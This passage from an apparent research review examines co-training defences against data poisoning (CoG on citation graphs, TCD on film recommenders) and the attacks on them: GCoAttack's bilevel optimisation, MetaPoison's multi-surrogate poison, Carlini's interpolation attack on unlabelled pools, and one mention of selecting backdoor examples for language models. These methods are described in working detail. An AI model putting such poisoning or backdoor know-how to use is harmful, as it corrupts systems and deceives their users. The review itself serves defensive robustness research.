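| Citeseer, CoG | 75.1% | 74.8% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 71.9% |
| Pubmed, GCN | 87.2% | 83.1% | 81.2% | 78.7% | 77.4% |
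| Pubmed, Pro-GNN | 87.3% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Pubmed, CoG | 87.6% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 86.0% |

With 20% of links changed, CoG was about 17 points more accurate than the GCN on Cora, and nine to ten points more accurate on the other two datasets. Unlike Cronus, it lost no accuracy when there was no attack. Pro-GNN held up slightly better on Pubmed, but it took over 100 times as long to train as a GCN, while CoG took about four times as long.

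The GCN uses features as well as links, so this version of CoG does not completely separate the views. Wu and colleagues tried replacing the GCN with a model that sees only links. On Cora with 20% of links changed, that model was 54.6% accurate by itself, but pairing it with a feature model gave about 81%, better than the 76.7% with the GCN.

Even then, the views don't fully meet the conditions of the original co-training theory. A model that used only features was 71.1% accurate on Cora, so features alone can't classify every document. Papers on the same narrow topic also tend to use similar words and cite one another, so the two views probably share some errors even without an attack.

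### An attack on both views

An attacker who knows about CoG would try to alter the features too. To test CoG against such attacks, Wu and colleagues divided a fixed total budget of 20% between links and features in different proportions. They report that CoG remained robust.

However, the attack took little account of how CoG works. Metattack calculates how small changes to the data would affect a trained model. This calculation fails in co-training because a tiny change can move a node into or out of the 250 most confident. Wu and colleagues therefore adapted Metattack to the feature model rather than to the whole co-training process. The attack was not designed to make both models wrong about the same nodes, or to control which pseudo-labels they exchanged.

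That coordination could matter a great deal, because neither model can correct the other on nodes where both are wrong. The attacker could also make the GCN very confident about nodes the feature model is unsure about, so that the GCN's wrong labels enter the training set. Temperature scaling may not prevent this, because it corrects a model's confidence over the whole validation set, not specifically on the attacked nodes.

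Wu and colleagues suggest that CoG is harder to attack because the co-training process is not differentiable, so an attacker can't use calculus to work backwards from the final errors to the most damaging changes. This is probably weak protection. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) designed attacks for seven graph defences, several of which had similar obstacles. They replaced these obstacles with smooth approximations or left them out while searching for an attack, then tested the attack on the complete defence.

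The seven defences included Pro-GNN and two others that CoG had outperformed. On average, the new attacks reduced measured robustness by 40%, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. One of the seven removes links between documents with dissimilar features, and Mujkanovic and colleagues developed a first working attack on it in about half an hour. *GPromptShield* (2026) explains that an attacker can defeat a defence that looks for a particular property of false links by adding only links without that property.

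Mujkanovic and colleagues did not test CoG, which does not rely on such a property. Their attacks changed only links, so they would affect CoG's feature model only through pseudo-labels. Changing the features is often harder. On a social network, for example, an attacker who alters a user's date of birth must also alter the user's age to keep the record consistent. But an attacker who controls whole accounts can choose both the links and the features, and could make both indicate the same wrong answer.

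## Three recommender models that teach one another, 2022

Blum and Mitchell's web pages and CoG's citation graphs each contained two kinds of information, but a film-rating site may have only a table of ratings. An attacker who registers fake users controls everything in those users' accounts. *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense* presents Triple Cooperative Defense (TCD) for this situation. In TCD, which closely resembles tri-training, three models supply missing ratings to one another.

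### Filling in the blanks

All three models use matrix factorisation, a standard way to predict ratings. Each model describes every user with 128 numbers and every film with another 128. To predict a rating, it multiplies each of the user's numbers by the matching number for the film and adds up the results:

r̂ = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p₁₂₈q₁₂₈

where r̂ is the predicted rating, the p's describe the user and the q's describe the film. One pair of numbers might come to reflect how much the user likes horror and how frightening the film is. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions are close to the known ratings. If fake users give five stars to the attacker's film and to several popular thrillers, training moves that film's numbers towards those of the thrillers. Its predicted rating then rises for real users who like thrillers.

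Most of the table is blank, because people rate only a few of the films on offer. The blank cells are TCD's unlabelled pool.

1. Train all three models on the known ratings, including any fake ones, for between one and four passes through the data.
2. For the first model, have the other two predict a rating for every blank cell, and round each prediction to a valid rating.
3. Wherever the two rounded ratings match, add that rating to the first model's training data, alongside the known ratings.
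4. Train the first model on the enlarged data for one pass.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second model and then for the third.
6. Discard the pseudo-labels and return to step 2, until training has lasted 40 passes in all.

The developer can then use any one of the three models, so making a recommendation takes no longer than before.

TCD relies on agreement between models because matrix factorisation gives no measure of confidence. A predicted rating of 4.2 looks the same whether the model based it on hundreds of relevant ratings or only two. More models would make the vote more reliable, but training time grows with the number of models, so TCD uses three.

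Rounding makes agreement a rough measure. Predictions of 3.6 and 4.4 count as agreement because both round to 4, while 3.4 and 3.6 count as disagreement even though they are closer together. Two models can also agree by chance. If each randomly gave three stars to half of the blank cells and four stars to the rest, they would agree on about half of them.

TCD omits two of tri-training's precautions. It does not test whether a batch of pseudo-labels is accurate enough to use, and it does not train the models on different samples of the data. The designers considered using different samples but rejected the idea because the table is so sparse. A sample would leave many users with too few ratings for the model to learn the numbers that describe them.

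The method relies on the pseudo-labels to keep the models different, since each model receives a different set. But the models start with the same architecture and the same poisoned ratings, so little except chance stops them from making the same mistakes. Wang and Zhou's theory of co-training suggests that training on one another's labels will make the models more alike.

### Five attacks on film ratings

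The designers tested TCD on three collections of film ratings. ML-100K and ML-1M both come from the MovieLens website.

| Dataset | Users | Films | Ratings | Share of cells filled | Ratings per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | 796 | 2,011 | 30,880 | 1.9% | 39 |
| ML-100K | 943 | 1,682 | 100,000 | 6.3% | 106 |
| ML-1M | 6,040 | 3,706 | 1,000,209 | 4.5% | 166 |

In each test, the attacker added fake profiles equal in number to 3% of the real users, each with as many ratings as the average user. The attacker could see 40% of the real data and used it to train a copy of the recommender for planning the attack.

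The five attacks differ mainly in how they fill out the fake profiles. The random attack draws ratings for other films from the overall distribution of ratings, and the average attack draws them from each film's own distribution. AUSH trains a generative network to produce profiles that resemble real ones. PGA and TNA treat the attack as an optimisation problem. TNA selects the most influential users and tries to rank the target film above the films at the top of their recommendation lists.

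Each attack promoted five films. In half of the tests, the designers chose these targets at random from all films, and in the other half from films with fewer than five ratings. They measured each target's hit ratio, which is how often it appeared in users' top 50 recommendations, and averaged the results over 30 repeats.

For comparison, they tested two forms of adversarial training, a method that makes small changes to a model's numbers during training so that the model becomes less sensitive to them. The standard form chooses the changes that increase the model's error the most, and the other chooses them at random.

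### How much of the damage TCD removed

The designers also used a score called robustness improvement, which they took from *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021), an earlier paper by three of the same four researchers:

RI = 1 − (HR_defended − HR_unattacked) / (HR_attacked − HR_unattacked)

HR is the target's hit ratio. A score of 1 means the defence restored the original hit ratio, and a score of 0 means it had no effect.

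On ML-100K, the TNA attack raised the hit ratio of the random targets from 2.44% to 23.55%, an increase of 21.11 percentage points. With TCD the hit ratio was 3.34%, only 0.90 points above the original, so TCD removed about 96% of the damage (1 − 0.90/21.11). On FilmTrust, the same attack raised the hit ratio from 16.28% to 54.63%, an increase of 38.35 points. TCD reduced it only to 40.86%, still 24.58 points above the original, so it removed about 36% of the damage.

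The table gives the target's hit ratio under the TNA attack, where lower is safer.

| Dataset and targets | No attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Random changes | TCD | Damage removed by TCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust, random | 16.3% | 54.6% | 53.5% | 54.9% | 40.9% | 36% |
| FilmTrust, unpopular | 0.0% | 42.8% | 42.5% | 44.4% | 4.2% | 90% |
| ML-100K, random | 2.4% | 23.6% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 3.3% | 96% |
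| ML-100K, unpopular | 0.0% | 30.1% | 36.2% | 29.9% | 0.2% | over 99% |
| ML-1M, random | 0.0% | 26.2% | 16.6% | 24.0% | 0.4% | 98% |
| ML-1M, unpopular | 0.0% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 2.7% | 97% |

The designers report that, on average across all the attacks, TCD removed more than 88% of the damage for random targets and more than 82% for unpopular ones. On the two MovieLens datasets, it performed almost equally well whether the attacker knew a small part of the data or all of it.

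These averages are hard to interpret because the score is misleading when an attack backfires, so the hit ratios themselves are a better guide. On FilmTrust, four of the five attacks on random targets backfired. One of them, the average attack, lowered the targets' hit ratio from 16.2% to 10.1%. In such a case, a defence scores higher if it raises the hit ratio again and lower if it reduces it further, although the attacker wanted the ratio to rise.

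The weak result on FilmTrust recurred when Wang and colleagues repeated the TNA attack on random targets in their follow-up. TCD reduced the hit ratio from 68.3% to 51.3%, compared with 20.7% without an attack, and so again removed about 36% of the damage. On ML-100K it removed all the damage. But under the AUSH attack on FilmTrust, TCD raised the random targets' hit ratio from 18.1% to 23.9%, which was higher than before the attack.

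The results for random targets may also depend on which films the designers chose. The average film on ML-1M appears in about 1.3% of top-50 lists, yet the random targets had an average hit ratio of 0.00% without an attack. That would be unlikely if each of the 30 repeats had used a new selection, so the repeats probably used the same five films. On FilmTrust, the average film appears in about 2.5% of lists, so the random targets' average of 16% means the five included at least one popular film.

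### Better recommendations for ordinary films

TCD made the model more accurate, whereas defences often make a model less accurate. For each user, the designers held back one film the user had rated. The hit ratio here measures how often that film appeared in the user's top 50, so higher is better. The table again shows the TNA attack on random targets.

| Dataset | No attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Random changes | TCD |
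|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | 82.6% | 80.8% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 86.4% |
| ML-100K | 20.0% | 19.9% | 19.3% | 19.7% | 29.0% |
| ML-1M | 8.3% | 7.5% | 5.4% | 7.1% | 11.0% |

A model trained with TCD on poisoned ratings gave better recommendations than an ordinary model trained on clean ratings. TCD must therefore do more than undo the damage from poisoning, since undoing it completely would only return the hit ratio to its value in the first column.

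The designers attribute the gain to the additional training data and the cooperation between the models, but a simpler mechanism may account for part of it. An ordinary matrix-factorisation model has very little information about a film with three or four ratings, so it can easily predict far too high a rating and put the film in many users' top 50. Hundreds of pseudo-labels of three or four stars would lower that prediction, and better-known films, including many of those held back for testing, would take its place. The same effect would push an obscure target film out of the lists whether or not the models had corrected one another's mistakes.

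### Can pseudo-labels outnumber the poison?

The designers expect the pseudo-labels to outnumber the fake ratings, which seems likely on ML-100K. The attacker adds about 28 fake users with 106 ratings each, or roughly 3,000 fake ratings, while the real users have left nearly 1.5 million cells of the rating matrix blank. If two models agree on half of those cells, the third receives about 740,000 pseudo-labels, and the fake share of its training data falls from about 3% to 0.35%.

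Some experimental evidence supports this. TCD's training time is proportional to the amount of data, so on ML-1M the designers normally used a random 20% of the agreed ratings. The model became more robust as they increased this share, although 20% already gave a large improvement.

But the values of the pseudo-labels matter more than their number. For example, an unpopular film on ML-100K with four real ratings of three stars and 28 fake ratings of five would have an average of 4.75. If two models agree on a rating for half of the other 939 real users, the third model gets about 470 new ratings of the film. These lower the average to 3.11 if they are all three stars, but raise it to 4.98 if the first two models have already learned to predict five. A real system would produce a mixture of ratings, but if the models all predicted five stars, TCD would add far more fake ratings than the fake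 users did.

The defence therefore depends heavily on what the models have learned by the time they first exchange labels. Brief pre-training may help, because after a few passes the models may still predict an ordinary three or four stars for most films. The experiments do not test this, because they varied the attacker's knowledge and the share of pseudo-labels but not the length of the pre-training.

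Outnumbering the fake ratings also doesn't explain why TCD did better on some datasets than on others. FilmTrust has about 1,700 blank cells for every fake rating, ML-100K has about 500, and ML-1M has about 140 after allowing for the 20% limit on pseudo-labels. If outnumbering were enough, TCD should have protected FilmTrust best, but it did worst there.

Poor pseudo-labels are a more likely explanation. The average FilmTrust user has rated only 39 films, so the models have less data to learn from. The designers similarly suspect that FilmTrust is too small to represent real data well. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because TCD removed 90% of the TNA attack's damage for unpopular films on the same dataset. Perhaps popularity matters too. If real users like a target film, the models are likely to agree on a high rating for it, and their pseudo-labels then reinforce the promotion.

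Wang and colleagues found that TCD protected less well against AUSH on FilmTrust when it used fewer pseudo-labels. They suspect that AUSH profiles resemble real ones so closely that the models agree on some false ratings, and that a larger number of sound pseudo-labels dilutes these. But a random 20% of the agreed ratings contains, on average, the same proportion of false ones as the full set, so using the full set doesn't dilute the false pseudo-labels. It does dilute the attacker's original ratings.

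### Do fake users stand out?

As a second explanation, the designers argue that attackers find it hard to learn how real users rate films, so fake profiles deviate from real ones and models have trouble learning them consistently. Co-training would then strengthen the patterns of real users and weaken those of fake ones. If that is right, the models' predictions for the attacker's film will tend to differ.

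A year later, two of the designers published contrary evidence. In *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense*, Xu, Wu and Lian (2023) plotted how a recommender trained on ML-1M internally represented real and fake users under two attacks, one of them PGA. The fake users were often mixed in with the real ones. They attribute this to the sparse data, which leaves large gaps where the model has seen no real users and its predictions are unreliable.

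Their recommender differed in type from TCD's, so the plots do not directly show what TCD's models learn. Still, on the random targets of ML-1M, TCD removed 81% of the damage from PGA, compared with 98% for TNA. In the follow-up, TCD removed over 98% of the damage from AUSH on the same targets, even though AUSH is designed specifically to produce realistic profiles, so resemblance to real users is evidently not decisive.

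A more direct test would count how often the models agree on a rating for the target film, and record what that rating is. The 2022 results include neither, nor do they include how often the agreed ratings are correct for ordinary films. The low hit ratios on MovieLens suggest that the models seldom agreed on very high ratings for the targets, but they don't show whether the models corrected one another or had not learned the attack.

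### Missing controls and later comparisons

The most important missing experiment would use pseudo-labels from a single model. A developer could train one model, use its rounded predictions to fill the same number of blank cells, and train it again. If the target's hit ratio fell just as far, the protection would come from the extra ratings and not from having three models. This is plausible because one network relabelling its own data achieved most of DivideMix's improvement on noisy labels. A simpler control would fill the blanks with each user's average rating, which requires no second model and cannot spread a wrong prediction about a particular film.

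The choice of competitors also favours TCD, because the 2022 experiments leave out two relevant defences. *Fight Fire with Fire*, the source of the robustness score, describes one that adds artificial users designed to reduce the model's error, and reports that it resisted five attacks on four datasets and improved ordinary recommendations in most cases. It would have been an obvious rival, since it also works by adding data but doesn't need three models. Xu and colleagues mention the other, a form of matrix factorisation that ignores the ratings it fits worst, much like small-loss selection.

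The two competitors that the designers included may have been weaker than necessary. The designers limited the changes in adversarial training to a size of 0.03, as a compromise between robustness and accuracy, but it still made the recommendations worse. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues found that adversarial training improved recommendations. They chose the size separately for each dataset, from a range of 0.1 to 1.0, although the two scales may not be equivalent. On Gowalla, a record of places that users visited, ordinary adversarial training raised the share of relevant places in users' top 20 from 11.35% to 13.06% when there was no attack.

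It made the attack's target less visible than an undefended matrix-factorisation model did in seven of 11 tests, and more visible in the other four. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) suggests that it can be hard to tune because attacks often affect only some users, which makes changes of the same size for everyone difficult to balance. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the size for each user, the target became less visible in all 11 tests, by between 39% and nearly 100%. Recommendations also improved, so a single model can gain both robustness and accuracy.

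It isn't clear which method is better. Zhang and colleagues did not test TCD, and their attacks were much weaker. Even without a defence, the targets appeared in the top 50 for fewer than 0.3% of users, compared with up to 86.5% in TCD's tests.

Other recent work has focused on detecting fake users, often in smaller numbers. In *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, Feng, Yang and colleagues added only 20, 60 or 100 fake users to ML-1M, where TCD's tests would have used about 180. They compared their detector with five others, but not with defences that leave the fake users in place. TCD should find it easier to outnumber the fake ratings overall in a smaller attack, but 20 fake ratings are still five times as many as the real ones for a film that only four people have rated.

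In their survey *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers have not yet systematically matched defences to the characteristics of attacks. The 2022 evaluation of TCD had a related gap, because all five attacks were designed for undefended recommenders. Wang and colleagues later developed two attacks, CoAttack and GCoAttack, and optimised the second against TCD.

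## Attacks optimised against all three models, 2023

In 2023, Wang and colleagues developed two attacks, CoAttack and GCoAttack, that were a harder test for TCD than the 2022 attacks. TCD still removed most of the damage on the two smaller datasets. It failed on ML-1M, where the randomly chosen target films appeared in more users' recommendations with the defence than without it.

### A problem with two levels

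An attacker chooses the fake ratings first, and the victim then trains on them. Success depends on how the retrained model behaves, so the attacker has to predict how training will respond to each possible set of fake ratings. Wang and colleagues write the problem as

min over R′ of L_atk(R, θ′), where θ′ is the θ that minimises L_train(R ∪ R′, θ)

R is the set of real ratings, R′ is the set of fake ratings, and θ is the model's parameters. L_train measures how badly the model fits the ratings, and L_atk measures how far the attacker is from the goal. The victim solves the inner problem by training the model, and the attacker solves the outer problem.

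For a push attack, L_atk compares the target film's predicted rating with that of the lowest-rated film on each real user's recommendation list. The loss falls as the target's predicted rating rises relative to that film's, and stops falling once the target is ahead by a fixed margin. Beyond that point, the attacker gains nothing by moving the target further up that user's list and does better to focus on other users.

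An exact solution takes a lot of computation, because the attacker would have to train a whole recommender to test each set of fake ratings. Many attacks avoid this by assuming that the fake ratings don't change the model, which makes the attacks weaker. A 2021 attack called DL does combine training with the attack, but it creates one fake user at a time and needs a full training run for each, so creating about 180 fake users on ML-1M takes about 180 runs.

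The inner problem should include the defence because the defence changes what the victim learns. In the earlier example of an unpopular film, an attacker who ignored TCD would expect an average rating of 4.75, but pseudo-labels could lower that average to 3.11.

Researchers still use the two-level formulation, for instance in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (2025). Attackers rarely have access to the victim's model, so they usually train a surrogate model to stand in for it.

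### From CoAttack to GCoAttack

CoAttack merges the two levels into a single objective:

min over R′ and θ of L_atk(R, θ) + L_train(R ∪ R′, θ)

The attacker trains one surrogate to fit the ratings and promote the target at the same time, then derives all the fake users' ratings from it. This takes one training run instead of 180 and lets the fake users complement one another, whereas DL finalises each one before starting the next.

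The shortcut is an approximation. Unlike the victim's model, the surrogate is trained partly to achieve the attacker's goal, so fake ratings that work on the surrogate may be less effective against the victim's model. Wang and colleagues therefore judge every attack by the target's hit ratio after the victim has trained its own model.

GCoAttack applies the same idea to the three models of TCD. In each round, the models exchange pseudo-labels as they would in the real defence. Model j then trains on the real and fake ratings and its pseudo-labels Pⱼ, with the attacker's goal included:

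L_atk(R, θⱼ) + L_train(R ∪ R′ ∪ Pⱼ, θⱼ)

Wang and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum game between attacker and defender. The attack simulates the defence more fully than the adaptive test of CoG, which targeted only one of the two models and left out the exchange of labels.

The attack may still not be the strongest possible one on TCD, because within each round the algorithm treats the pseudo-labels as fixed. It does not search directly for fake ratings that would make two models agree on five stars for the target.

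Both attacks assume the attacker has 40% of the real ratings and knows which type of recommender the victim uses, but not its trained parameters. Wang and colleagues consider this realistic because companies such as Amazon and Netflix have disclosed their algorithms. For GCoAttack, the attacker must also know or guess that the victim uses TCD.

### Results with the defence on

The table gives the targets' hit ratios, where lower is safer.

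| Dataset and targets | No attack | DL, no defence | DL, TCD | CoAttack, no defence | CoAttack, TCD | GCoAttack, no defence | GCoAttack, TCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust, random | 20.7% | 51.9% | 18.1% | 64.4% | 16.9% | 85.8% | 17.2% |
| FilmTrust, unpopular | 0.0% | 6.0% | 1.3% | 44.3% | 1.2% | 72.6% | 3.6% |
| ML-100K, random | 5.4% | 39.5% | 9.4% | 42.8% | 9.8% | 50.1% | 10.3% |
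| ML-100K, unpopular | 0.0% | 83.0% | 0.3% | 98.8% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| ML-1M, random | 0.0% | 22.4% | 8.4% | 22.6% | 35.9% | 26.6% | 36.6% |
| ML-1M, unpopular | 0.0% | 97.4% | 14.4% | 99.0% | 80.5% | 99.8% | 86.4% |

On ML-100K, TCD cut GCoAttack's hit ratio for random target films from 50.08% to 10.26%. This reversed 89% of the increase caused by the attack, but the films still appeared almost twice as often as before it. On FilmTrust, the hit ratio fell below its pre-attack level. Some of the attack's effect may still remain there, since TCD put the target films in only 12% to 13% of lists under three of the weaker attacks. Wang and colleagues do not report how often TCD recommends these films when there is no attack.

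On ML-1M, GCoAttack's hit ratio with TCD rose from 26.62% to 36.62% for random targets and fell only from 99.78% to 86.44% for unpopular ones. Adversarial training, which usually did worse than TCD, lowered the hit ratio for random targets to 18.4% but gave almost no protection for unpopular ones.

A developer who checked only the accuracy of normal recommendations would have missed this and concluded that TCD was working well. Under GCoAttack on random targets, the films held back for testing appeared in 12.4% of top-50 lists with TCD, compared with 10.3% for an undefended model trained on clean data.

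The attacker's knowledge of TCD explains little of the defence's failure. CoAttack does not account for TCD, yet it reached 35.9% of users with random targets and 80.5% with unpopular ones. Including TCD in the optimisation added less than one percentage point for random targets and six points for unpopular ones. The increase from DL to CoAttack was larger, which suggests that optimising all the fake users together mattered more.

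An attack's strength against an undefended model also does not predict its strength against TCD. With 40% of the ratings and no defence, AUSH was slightly stronger than GCoAttack on the random targets of ML-1M (31.7% against 30.0%), but TCD reduced AUSH's figure to 0.5%. On FilmTrust, the older TNA attack did best against TCD.

### Averages and misplaced numbers

Wang and colleagues claim the same average reductions in damage as *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense*, over 88% for random targets and over 82% for unpopular ones, although they tested eight attacks instead of five. The new results support the claim for unpopular targets, where the robustness score averages about 84% over the 24 combinations of attack and dataset. They don't support it for random targets, where the average is about 81% using the printed numbers and about 72% after correcting the FilmTrust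 errors described below.

Even a correct average would be a poor measure of how well TCD protects against an attacker who can choose the most effective method. On ML-1M, TCD reduced the damage from GCoAttack by 13% for unpopular targets and increased it by 38% for random ones.

Some of the undefended hit ratios in the follow-up are in the wrong place. The paper reports these ratios twice, once to compare attacks and once to compare defences, and the two sets should match for an attacker who has 40% of the ratings. For the random targets of ML-1M, however, six of the eight figures in the defence comparison, including those for CoAttack and GCoAttack, match the attack comparison's figures for an attacker who has 20%.

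With the 40% figures, TCD raised GCoAttack's hit ratio from 30.0% to 36.6%, and CoAttack's from 24.8% to 35.9%. Without a defence, GCoAttack's hit ratio on these targets never exceeded 33.6%, however much data the attacker had. The conclusion that TCD made the attacks more effective therefore still holds, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

For random targets on FilmTrust, an extra number has shifted the undefended results for AUSH, PGA and TNA one column to the right and displaced the result for DL. TCD lowered TNA's hit ratio from 68.3% to 51.3%, but the misprint makes it look like a rise from 12.5%. The table above uses the correct figure for DL, and the error does not affect CoAttack or GCoAttack. CoAttack's undefended result for unpopular targets on ML-100K appears as both 98.76% and 89.76%, but TCD reduced it to 0.1%, so the conclusion is the same with either figure.

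The markers of statistical significance are also unreliable. They mark TCD as significantly better than the other defences for every attack on the random targets of ML-1M, including the two against which adversarial training did about twice as well.

The hit ratios under defence appear only once, so they cannot be checked in the same way. But TCD's results on ML-1M are poor for both new attacks and both kinds of target, so a single misplaced number could not explain them.

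### Why ML-1M might differ

Wang and colleagues do not discuss the failure on ML-1M. One possible cause is the 20% limit on pseudo-labels there. For example, a film might have four real ratings and about 180 five-star ratings from fake users. If two models agreed on a rating for half of the remaining users, the film would get about 3,000 pseudo-labels without the limit, or 17 for each fake rating, the same ratio as on ML-100K. With the limit, it would get only about 600, or 3.3 for each fake rating. If all the other ratings were three stars, the film's average would be 3.46 with the limit and 3.11 without it.

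The limit cannot be the whole explanation, because under it TCD reduced two other attacks, TNA and AUSH, to about 3% for unpopular targets on the same dataset. Sparsity is an unlikely cause, since TCD resisted GCoAttack on FilmTrust, which is sparser than ML-1M. Dataset size may matter, partly because a larger dataset gives the attacker more fake users to coordinate. The attacker had about 180 on ML-1M, compared with 28 on ML-100K and 24 on FilmTrust.

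Having too few reliable pseudo-labels would weaken the protection but would not alone push the random targets above their undefended level. Perhaps the models agreed on high ratings for the targets and passed the attack on to one another, as Wang and colleagues suspect happened with AUSH's realistic profiles on FilmTrust. Or TCD may have lowered inflated predictions for other obscure films, leaving the targets with less competition.

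A few experiments could separate these explanations. If the 20% limit explains the difference, imposing it on ML-100K should raise GCoAttack's hit ratio well above 10.3%, and removing it on ML-1M should lower the hit ratio there. Training on 943 users drawn at random from ML-1M, with all the agreed ratings, would test the effect of dataset size. The most direct test would record which ratings the models agree on for the target film in each round. Each setting would need a re-optimised GCoAttack, because the original version also assumed the 20% limit.

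On ML-1M, GCoAttack with unpopular targets still reached 86.4% of users when the defence used 20% of the pseudo-labels. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that 20% to 30% is enough for satisfactory robustness on that dataset therefore cannot be true of this attack.

### Poison made for several models at once

Much of the difference between TCD's models comes from their random starting weights, and experiments on image classifiers show that an attacker can overcome such differences. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) introduced a clean-label attack that approximates the two-level problem by simulating a couple of training steps ahead. Poison optimised against a single surrogate fitted that network at that moment of its training and failed on newly trained ones. The researchers therefore optimised the poison against 24 copies at different stages of training, and regularly restarted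 copies from new random weights.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, new networks gave the target image the attacker's label in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the architecture and the classes. Poison made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on other architectures. It also worked on Google's AutoML service, which hides its architecture and training procedure from users, but succeeded only a little over 15% of the time there with 0.5% of the data poisoned.

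Whether agreement between models helps against such poison depends on how often the poison fools a single model. If it fools each of three models 72% of the time, independently, it fools at least two of them 81% of the time, so a majority vote makes the attack more successful. If it fools each model only 15% of the time, it fools at least two about 6% of the time. Successes on real models are probably not independent, because Huang and colleagues found some target images easier to attack than others.

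*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes an attack that surrounds the target with several poison images in a network's feature space. A linear classifier that puts all the poison images on the "dog" side must also put everything between them there, including the target. The earlier attack by Shafahi and colleagues needed the poison to be very close to the target in feature space, which is difficult to arrange in a network the attacker has never seen. The newer attack transfers better when the attacker randomly disables parts of the surrogate networks during optimisation, which imitates a larger collection of networks.

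One surrogate is sometimes enough. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), poison made on one network also caused the intended errors in other architectures when 0.1% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were poisoned. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that poisoning transfers best when the surrogate and the victim are well aligned, meaning roughly that the same changes to the data shift both models in the same direction. Cinà and colleagues cite evidence that the attack is more effective when the surrogate is about as complex as the victim. An attacker who knows that a developer is training three similar models can easily choose such a surrogate.

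Knowing exactly which model is the victim can help an attacker less than expected. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) used a standard estimate of each training example's influence to select backdoor examples for each of ten language models. Against every model, at least one selection made for another model was more effective than the selection made for that model.

Using different types of recommender should make TCD harder to attack. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, tested an existing attack on ML-1M that raised the targets' hit ratio by 32% on its surrogate. On three other types of recommender, the increase was only 16% to 22%. They then changed the attacker's objective to

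min over R′ of the largest L_atk(R, θ\* + Δ) with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

where θ\* is the trained surrogate and Δ a small change to its numbers. The attacker now optimises against the version of the surrogate, within a distance ε, on which the poison works worst. Xie and colleagues report that this significantly improved transfer to other recommenders, so a mixture of types would raise the cost of an attack without ruling it out.

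## Poison that every model learns with confidence, 2021–2025

Attacks such as GCoAttack and MetaPoison take a lot of planning. An attacker who poisons the unlabelled pool can avoid much of this work because the victim's own models produce the wrong labels. Backdoors can also mislead both models, since two networks that learn a trigger early are likely to agree on the attacker's label. Several defences from this period therefore gave their two models different roles, training one to learn the poison.

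### A wrong label that spreads from image to image

In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) considered a developer who has a few labelled images and collects many unlabelled ones from the internet. The attacker can upload images but not label them, and wants the model to misclassify one chosen image, for example by labelling a particular cat "dog".

The attack exploits the way these training methods spread labels. A model that is confident about a labelled image soon becomes confident about very similar images, and their pseudo-labels then help it to label others. Correct labels can spread this way from 40 labelled images to a pool of 50,000. The attacker adds a series of images that changes gradually, for example from a labelled dog to a target cat. The label "dog" is correct at the start of the series, and no step is large enough to stop it from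 spreading, so it eventually reaches the cat. In one run that Carlini tracked, the model had learned the first image after ten passes through the data and mislabelled the target image at about the 80th.

In earlier co-training simulations by Balcan and colleagues, a few accidental links joined clusters with different labels, which let labels spread from one class to another. Carlini's attacker creates such a link deliberately.

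Carlini tested three leading methods (MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch) on three image collections. The attack succeeded in 67% of trials when the attacker's images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, which is about 50 images on CIFAR-10. At 0.5% it succeeded in 91% of trials. The attack did not reduce the model's accuracy on other images. An attacker who knew none of the labelled examples needed more images. When that attacker's images made up 1% of the unlabelled data, the model gave the target the intended label only about half the time, although it mislabelled the target in every trial.

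More accurate training methods were easier to attack. Four older methods, which reached roughly 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, rarely gave the target the attacker's label, while the three leading methods did so more than 80% of the time in the same test. Carlini then made the leading methods less accurate by using a smaller network and less training, and the attack succeeded less often as their accuracy fell. A method that is good at spreading correct labels is probably also good at spreading a wrong one. More human labels protected MixMatch on CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded in five of eight trials with 40 labels and one of eight with 4,000. They did not protect FixMatch, where the attack succeeded in seven of eight trials with either number of labels.

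### Catching the spread

A developer can look for the attacker's images by grouping similar images together, because the attacker's images resemble one another. When Carlini grouped the pool by pixel similarity, the poisoned images were in the largest group, and removing that group stopped the attack. But an attacker who knows how the developer measures similarity can vary the images so that they no longer count as similar.

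Carlini's second defence watches how the model's predictions change during training. An ordinary image gets its pseudo-label through the influence of many others, whereas each of the attacker's images depends mainly on its neighbours in the series. After every pass, the developer records how much each image's predicted probabilities have changed. The influence of image i on image j is then

‖(changes for i) − (changes for j, one pass later)‖²

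A small value means j's predictions follow i's. The developer averages this value over the five images with the closest match and removes any image whose average is unusually low. In a typical run, ordinary images averaged about 0.02, and every poisoned image was below 0.0002.

The method separated poisoned from clean images perfectly whenever the attack had worked. When the attack had failed, it still found all the poison but also removed 0.1% of the clean images. The clean images that came closest to removal were near-duplicates, which also influence one another strongly, so losing them would do little harm. Training takes twice as long because the developer trains once to find the poison and again without it. Carlini expects future attacks to defeat this defence too.

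### Would a second model help?

Carlini attacked one model at a time. The effect of adding a second model that uses the same pool would depend on how the two exchange labels. If the attack fools each model 67% of the time and their errors are independent, it fools both 45% of the time, so requiring the models to agree would help. But it fools at least one of them 89% of the time, and in the original form of co-training, one confident model is enough to pass a label to the other. Adding a second model could therefore make the attack more successful.

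Some of Carlini's attacks failed because the wrong label stopped spreading partway along the series of images. A second model could carry the label past that point if it confidently assigned it to the next image. Under an agreement rule, the label would spread only if both models assigned it at every step.

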